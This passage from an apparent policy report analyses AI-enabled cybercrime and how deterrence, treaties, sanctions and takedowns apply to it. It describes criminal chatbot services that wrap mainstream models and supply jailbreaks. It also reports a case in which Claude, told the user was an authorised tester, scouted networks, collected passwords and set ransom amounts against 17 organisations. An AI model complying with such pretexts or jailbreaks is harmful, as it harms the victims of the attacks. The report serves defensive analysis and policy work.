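Mazarr doubts that a sudden seizure of power by one state is the main danger. Superintelligence will probably arrive unevenly and in many small steps, and meanwhile separate threats will grow in number. Someone may try to make a new pathogen, for instance, or use AI to attack a power company. Few of these threats will come from great powers, and great powers will not stop them by attacking each other's data centres. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, cooperate on shared fears such as biological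 terrorism, and put most of their effort into resilience. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also favours resilience over slowing AI down.

### Giving defenders the strong models first

Much of that resilience is deterrence by denial, and Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use AI to provide it. Anthropic says the project aims to give defenders a "head start". Unlike MAIM, this approach does not require anyone to identify the attacker or judge a foreign laboratory's progress. Repairing a flaw prevents anyone from exploiting it, whether an intelligence agency or a teenager with a downloaded model.

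The first results show that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, an estimated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6 per cent as real. That is a good rate, but maintainers still have to weed out the roughly one report in ten that is false.

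Repair has been much slower. According to the digital agency Mostly Serious, Anthropic said in its technical write-up on the model that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws found by then. By 22 May they had patched 75 serious flaws, about 1 per cent of the 6,202. At the pace of those first six or seven weeks, the rest would take about ten years. The pace should improve, because Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of the serious flaws, but faster reporting would not give maintainers more time to fix them. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* identifies the bottleneck as sorting the reports and getting fixes to users.

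Organisations with their own engineers did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and most people's browsers update automatically. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found about 2,000 flaws in its critical systems. Early access seems to have worked well for large software companies but much less well for volunteer projects, whose code often runs inside those companies' products.

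These figures count discoveries and repairs, but deterrence by denial depends on attacks failing. A better test would compare break-in rates for software that the partners scanned and similar software that nobody scanned. The comparison would have to allow for attackers studying published patches, so an early rise in attacks on users who update slowly would not prove that the scanning was a mistake.

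The head start is also short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese model may well be weaker, but seven months is not long for a hospital that has to test each update before installing it on medical equipment. The head start can also be interrupted, as when the June export order cut off defensive users' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Hendrycks considers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "offense dominant", meaning that attackers have the advantage, and the slow repairs somewhat support that view.

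Defending against biological attacks is even harder. If a model helps defenders foresee a dangerous pathogen, they still have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, whereas software can be updated automatically. It is still worth giving vaccine researchers and companies that screen DNA orders early access to models, but in biology this cannot replace keeping the most dangerous help away from attackers.

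## Criminal AI services and the limits of punishment

Criminals have no data centres for a rival state to sabotage, so the threat meant to restrain them is that police will arrest them or seize their money and equipment. How well this threat works depends partly on where they get their AI. Some buy services made for crime, while others misuse the models everyone else uses.

### The trade since WormGPT

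An anonymous seller began advertising WormGPT in July 2023 as a chatbot without ethical limits, and FraudGPT appeared nine days later. The Strategist's *Malicious AI arrives on the dark web* (2023) warned the following month that such products might be scams aimed at other criminals. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT's creator soon shut it down and blamed the publicity. Other sellers have used the name since.

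| Service | First seen | Price | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | July 2023 | €100 a month or €550 a year | GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | $200 a month or $1,700 a year | Reportedly GPT-3 |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | Custom-built, according to its creator |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access | Undisclosed |
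| EvilTokens | February 2026 | $1,500 to join, then $500 a month | Several, not all of them named |

Many sellers put a wrapper around someone else's model instead of building their own. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes a wrapper as a layer of software between an official model and its users. The wrapper supplies the jailbreak, so the buyer does not need to know one. Thrive, a technology services firm, says that later products called WormGPT and FraudGPT wrap Grok and Mixtral. xAI can close an account that a wrapper uses to reach its hosted Grok models, but Mixtral is an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it.

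Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University tested criminal AI services on malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, and found that most performed poorly, according to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*. But the services cost far less than traditional malware, so a buyer might accept a high failure rate. When Unit 42 tried WormGPT 4, the tool produced a ransom note and a working script to encrypt a victim's PDF files. The buyer would still have to break into the victim's network before using them.

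Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the trade is fraudulent. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that some services were useful, some were public models repackaged at inflated prices, and many were deceptive or soon disappeared. Two public websites sold access to "WormGPT" with no verifiable link to the original developer. SOCRadar, another security company, thinks each site either sold a wrapper around an existing model or took payments and provided nothing. In February 2026 someone posted what they said was the customer database of one of these sites, with more than 19,000 users. If it is genuine, police have access to a list of the site's paying customers.

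New criminal AI services keep appearing. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reports on MessiahGPT, which researchers at the security company Trellix examined. It came with a free trial, several subscription levels and a support community. Paubox, an email security company, notes that no independent test supports the claim that MessiahGPT outperforms mainstream models. A month later, the security company Sophos found Luciferus, another subscription service. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes it as capable of generating malware.

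APEX AI may be harder to police than either, because each buyer runs the software privately. Trellix points out that no AI provider can see what the buyer does or ban the account, and that the software keeps working if the seller's servers disappear. Trellix could not verify whether APEX AI does what its advertisement promises.

### Criminals on mainstream models

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health services, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. Claude looked for weak points in networks, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files and read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

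In the ransom notes, the criminal generally demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin in return for not publishing the data. These sums do not show how much the criminal earned. But the campaign involved work that would previously have needed a team. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a filter to recognise similar activity.

A year later, criminals were also stealing access to the models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 on suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software use a model, in other break-ins. An attacker with a stolen key uses the model at the customer's expense and under the customer's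 name, and one stolen key kept working for about three weeks.

Some sellers in this trade cheat their buyers. Another group sold cut-price access to Claude, but secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' passwords.

Less experienced people use mainstream models too. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Japanese authorities accused a teenager of using ChatGPT to develop software that disrupted an anime company's services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the 832 banned accounts Anthropic analysed, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This figure indicates what detected criminals wanted from the model, but not how many of their tools worked.

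Misuse of mainstream models appears to matter more than use of the branded criminal ones. A single Claude user may have hit 17 organisations, whereas the public evidence on WormGPT 4 consists largely of advertisements, a few test results and a channel with 571 subscribers. ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors underground forums, finds that criminals are putting less effort into dedicated criminal models and more into jailbreaking commercial models or using uncensored open-weight ones. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* says the criminal AI market had consolidated around selling jailbreaks by the end of 2025.

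The comparison between hosted and downloaded models is much less certain, because nobody can count the misuse of private copies. EvilTokens is also hard to classify, because its operators allegedly sold a service made for fraud that relied on general-purpose models. On present evidence, it is the most harmful service in the table, with more than 12,000 compromised inboxes.

### An illustrative example of deterrence

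The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $50,000 from an attack, values the likely penalty at a loss of $1 million, and has a 1 per cent chance of suffering it. Deterrence by punishment requires *p* × *L* > *G*, but here

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000,

which is only a fifth of the expected gain. The attack is worth attempting.

The gain is again *G* = *s* × *V* − *c*. Suppose the attack has a 10 per cent chance (*s*) of bringing in $550,000 (*V*) and costs $5,000 to try (*c*), about what a customer who joined EvilTokens in February 2026 and stayed until September would have paid. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held constant, before the attack stopped being worthwhile.

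| Term | In the example | Deters if | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of punishment | 1% | above 5% | Raises it if a provider keeps records; lowers it if the criminal uses a private copy or a stolen key |
| *L*, loss from punishment | $1 million | above $5 million | Little directly |
| *s*, chance of success | 10% | below about 2.7% | Raises it for attackers; lowers it when defenders repair flaws first |
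| *V*, value of success | $550,000 | below $150,000 | Raises it by finding the richest victims and setting the ransom |
| *c*, cost of trying | $5,000 | above $45,000 | Lowers it by replacing skilled labour |

Longer prison sentences are the easiest change for a legislature to make, and probably the least useful. In September 2026 an American court sentenced Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian member of the Conti ransomware gang, to four years in prison. *Ukrainian Conti Ransomware Member Gets 4 Years in US Prison* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gang had targeted more than 1,000 victims. A 20-year sentence would not necessarily seem five times as bad to someone deciding whether to join such a gang, because the later years are distant. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment.

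Raising that chance is difficult for a different reason. In the example, *p* might consist of a 20 per cent chance that investigators identify the criminal and a 5 per cent chance that a court punishes the criminal once identified:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Even if investigators identified every criminal, *p* would rise only to 5 per cent, the break-even point. If they still identified only one in five but courts punished half of those, *p* would be 10 per cent and the expected penalty $100,000. In this case, reaching suspects is a bigger obstacle than identifying them.

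AI weakens deterrence further by letting one person attack more often. Twenty such attacks would bring in an expected $1 million. If each carried an independent 1 per cent risk of punishment, the chance of being punished for at least one would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. A single $1 million penalty for the whole series would then have an expected cost of only about $180,000.

AI may also change who gets caught. Anthropic found that sophisticated methods are no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, since a lone operator with AI can now resemble a state agency. But inexperienced criminals still make mistakes. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed an internet address used in the operation and ran a stolen-card shop on a domain imitating the French police.

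### Treaties, extradition and sanctions

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty for pursuing online criminals across borders. It requires its members to criminalize hacking and related offences, preserve electronic evidence and help one another's investigators. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports 82 members, among them the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Russia helped to prepare the treaty but never signed it.

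Its Article 6 fits sellers of criminal AI rather well. The article covers making or selling a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, with the intention that someone use it to commit one, and exempts tools for authorised testing. It can therefore apply to the seller of a chatbot built to write ransomware without applying to the developer of a general coding model. HexStrike AI, made for testing but attractive to criminals, would be a harder case because a prosecutor would have to prove what its developer intended.

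The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, might eventually reach more countries. It gives governments a legal route to share electronic evidence and to freeze, confiscate and return criminal proceeds. Russia first proposed the treaty, and its parliament was due to receive it by the end of 2026 for ratification with reservations. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed by early December but only three had ratified. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and the United States has not signed it.

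The treaty does not need a special article on AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) explains that the treaty's offences are technologically neutral, so fraud is an offence even when a model writes the email. Russia and China still want a supplementary protocol that adds more crimes. Russia's draft includes the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and certain historical content, while China's would cover using AI to intentionally spread false information.

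Under another Chinese proposal, more relevant to the criminal trade, providers of payment, advertising and technical services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them. This would put pressure on the companies that criminals depend on, but "should have known" could make a hosting company responsible for messages it had no practical way of checking. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before governments add offences. Governments are to discuss the protocol in January 2027, probably before the convention is in force.

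Extradition shows why treaties alone may not raise *p* enough. Irish police arrested Lytvynenko in 2023, and Ireland extradited him to the United States more than two years later. If he had been a Russian citizen living in Russia, he could not have been extradited, because the Russian constitution forbids extraditing citizens. Under both cybercrime treaties, a state that refuses to extradite a national is meant to consider prosecuting that person itself, but the treaties cannot make it prosecute vigorously. The UN norm against harbouring attackers has the same weakness.

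Governments use sanctions when they can identify a criminal but cannot arrest them. Sanctions can freeze assets and make it illegal for victims to pay, which lowers *V*. The United States sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019. The gang responded by renaming its ransomware so victims would not know whom they were paying. Sanctions work better on a supplier that needs a stable reputation, such as a hosting company or a cryptocurrency exchange, than on a gang that can change its name.

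Seizing servers interrupts a crime without requiring police to find the person responsible. In January 2026 Microsoft and police acted against RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers for as little as $24 a month. Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026) describes lawsuits in the United States and Britain and server seizures by German and other European authorities.

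Microsoft argues that quick disruption, like the threat of arrest, can deter crime. Disruption does raise criminals' costs for a while. But Microsoft (2026) also acknowledges that attackers often move to another service when a popular one closes, and presents this as evidence that sustained pressure prevents any one service from dominating. It makes little difference to victims whether the market has one large supplier or several smaller ones. The useful measure would be whether total losses fall, which the number of seized servers does not show.

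### Arrests of sellers

In September 2026, British police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, who allegedly operated EvilTokens. Officers suspect them of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). Police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft believes other people helped run the service.

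No seller of an AI crime tool appears to have been convicted so far, even though such tools have been publicly advertised for more than three years. Investigations take time, however, and prosecutors may charge an AI seller with ordinary fraud. In August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs publicly identified a Portuguese programmer behind WormGPT, and no prosecution seems to have followed. The case suggests that identifying a seller does not always lead to punishment, though prosecutors may have seen too little evidence of a crime.

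Police do catch other cybercriminals, including across borders. In August 2026 Australian police, working with the FBI, charged two men over a worm that had spread through open-source software. Cluley reports in *Shai-Hulud hackers* that the gang's victims included OpenAI. Arrests like these may deter people in countries that cooperate, but they will have less effect on someone who can run the same business from a country that doesn't.

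### EvilTokens from model to victim

EvilTokens gave its customers 44 ready-made email themes, such as invoices and shared files. The email led victims to enter a short code on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, thinking it was a routine check. This gave the criminal access to their mailbox without a password. The service's AI then summarised the messages, identified the people who could approve payments and suggested whom to impersonate. According to Microsoft, searching a mailbox for such opportunities had previously taken criminals days or weeks and now took minutes.

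The operators needed several outside companies, and Microsoft took advantage of this in its lawsuit. It worked with dozens of other companies to seize 50 websites and disable 150 more domains. The table traces the service from the model to the victim and shows where each form of governance could apply.

| Step | What EvilTokens used | Norm | Licence | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several AI models; OpenAI helped with the takedown | Providers warn one another about abusive customers | Providers must check customers who seek sensitive help | Closing accounts and reporting their owners |
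| Host | Hosting and cloud companies | States act when told of criminal servers on their territory | Hosts must verify who rents their servers | Court-ordered seizure |
| Payment | Subscriptions, and referral rewards in cryptocurrency | Exchanges share information about suspicious accounts | Exchanges must identify their customers | Freezing funds, sanctions and money-laundering charges |
| Victim | Mailboxes at more than 10,000 organisations | Companies promptly warn others of an attack | No useful role | Denial, by blocking the sign-in method |

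The model was probably the easiest component to replace. If OpenAI closed an account, the operators could switch to another provider or install an open-weight model, and customers might notice only different answers. The websites were harder to replace all at once because both customers and victims had to reach them. Payments also left traces. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) mentions the referral scheme, and the investigators enlisted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency.

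Blocking the sign-in method protects the victim whichever AI model the criminal uses. Microsoft designed the method for devices that lack a convenient keyboard, such as smart televisions and printers, so many organisations could turn it off for most employees with little disruption. This would not stop every phishing attack, but it would remove the weakness that let EvilTokens get past multifactor authentication, the extra check that many companies rely on when a password leaks.

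Software like APEX AI would leave fewer places to intervene, because authorities could not cut off all the customers by seizing one central website. The seller would still have to take payments, and each buyer would still need a way to reach victims, but investigators would have to find those buyers one by one.

### How states keep chemicals from terrorists

To stop bombers who expect to die in their attacks, governments try to keep the ingredients out of reach rather than relying mainly on the threat of prison. Since 2021 an EU regulation has barred shops from selling strong hydrogen peroxide, which can be used to make explosives, to members of the public without a licence. Sellers must report suspicious purchases, thefts and significant losses within 24 hours. Britain has a similar licensing system that also covers certain poisons.

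These rules rely on honest sellers, who lose little by refusing a suspicious customer because few households need strong peroxide. A terrorist who wants more has to risk another purchase. A company that hosts an AI model is in a similar position to the shop, but far more of its customers have a good reason to ask for something dangerous. Anthropic already shares intelligence about abusive customers with the authorities when it thinks this appropriate. A law could require providers to report defined warning signs and penalize those that deliberately ignore them.

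Imposing such a duty on the operators of EvilTokens would be useless, because they intend to serve criminals. The government has to act on their suppliers instead. This is more complicated than regulating sales of peroxide, because a criminal service can combine models, servers and payment companies in several countries and replace any of them.

Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, while the cybercrime conventions bind only the states that join them. The Security Council could in theory impose a general duty to prosecute ransomware gangs, but Russia could veto it.

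Most criminals want money, which in one respect makes them easier to discourage than terrorists. Making extortion less profitable could therefore work even if police cannot reach the extortionist. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A credible ban would cut *V* for attacks on them, whatever model the attackers used. The ban would be hard to maintain the first time a hospital could not restore its records without paying, but if the government made an exception, every gang would learn that the ban was negotiable.
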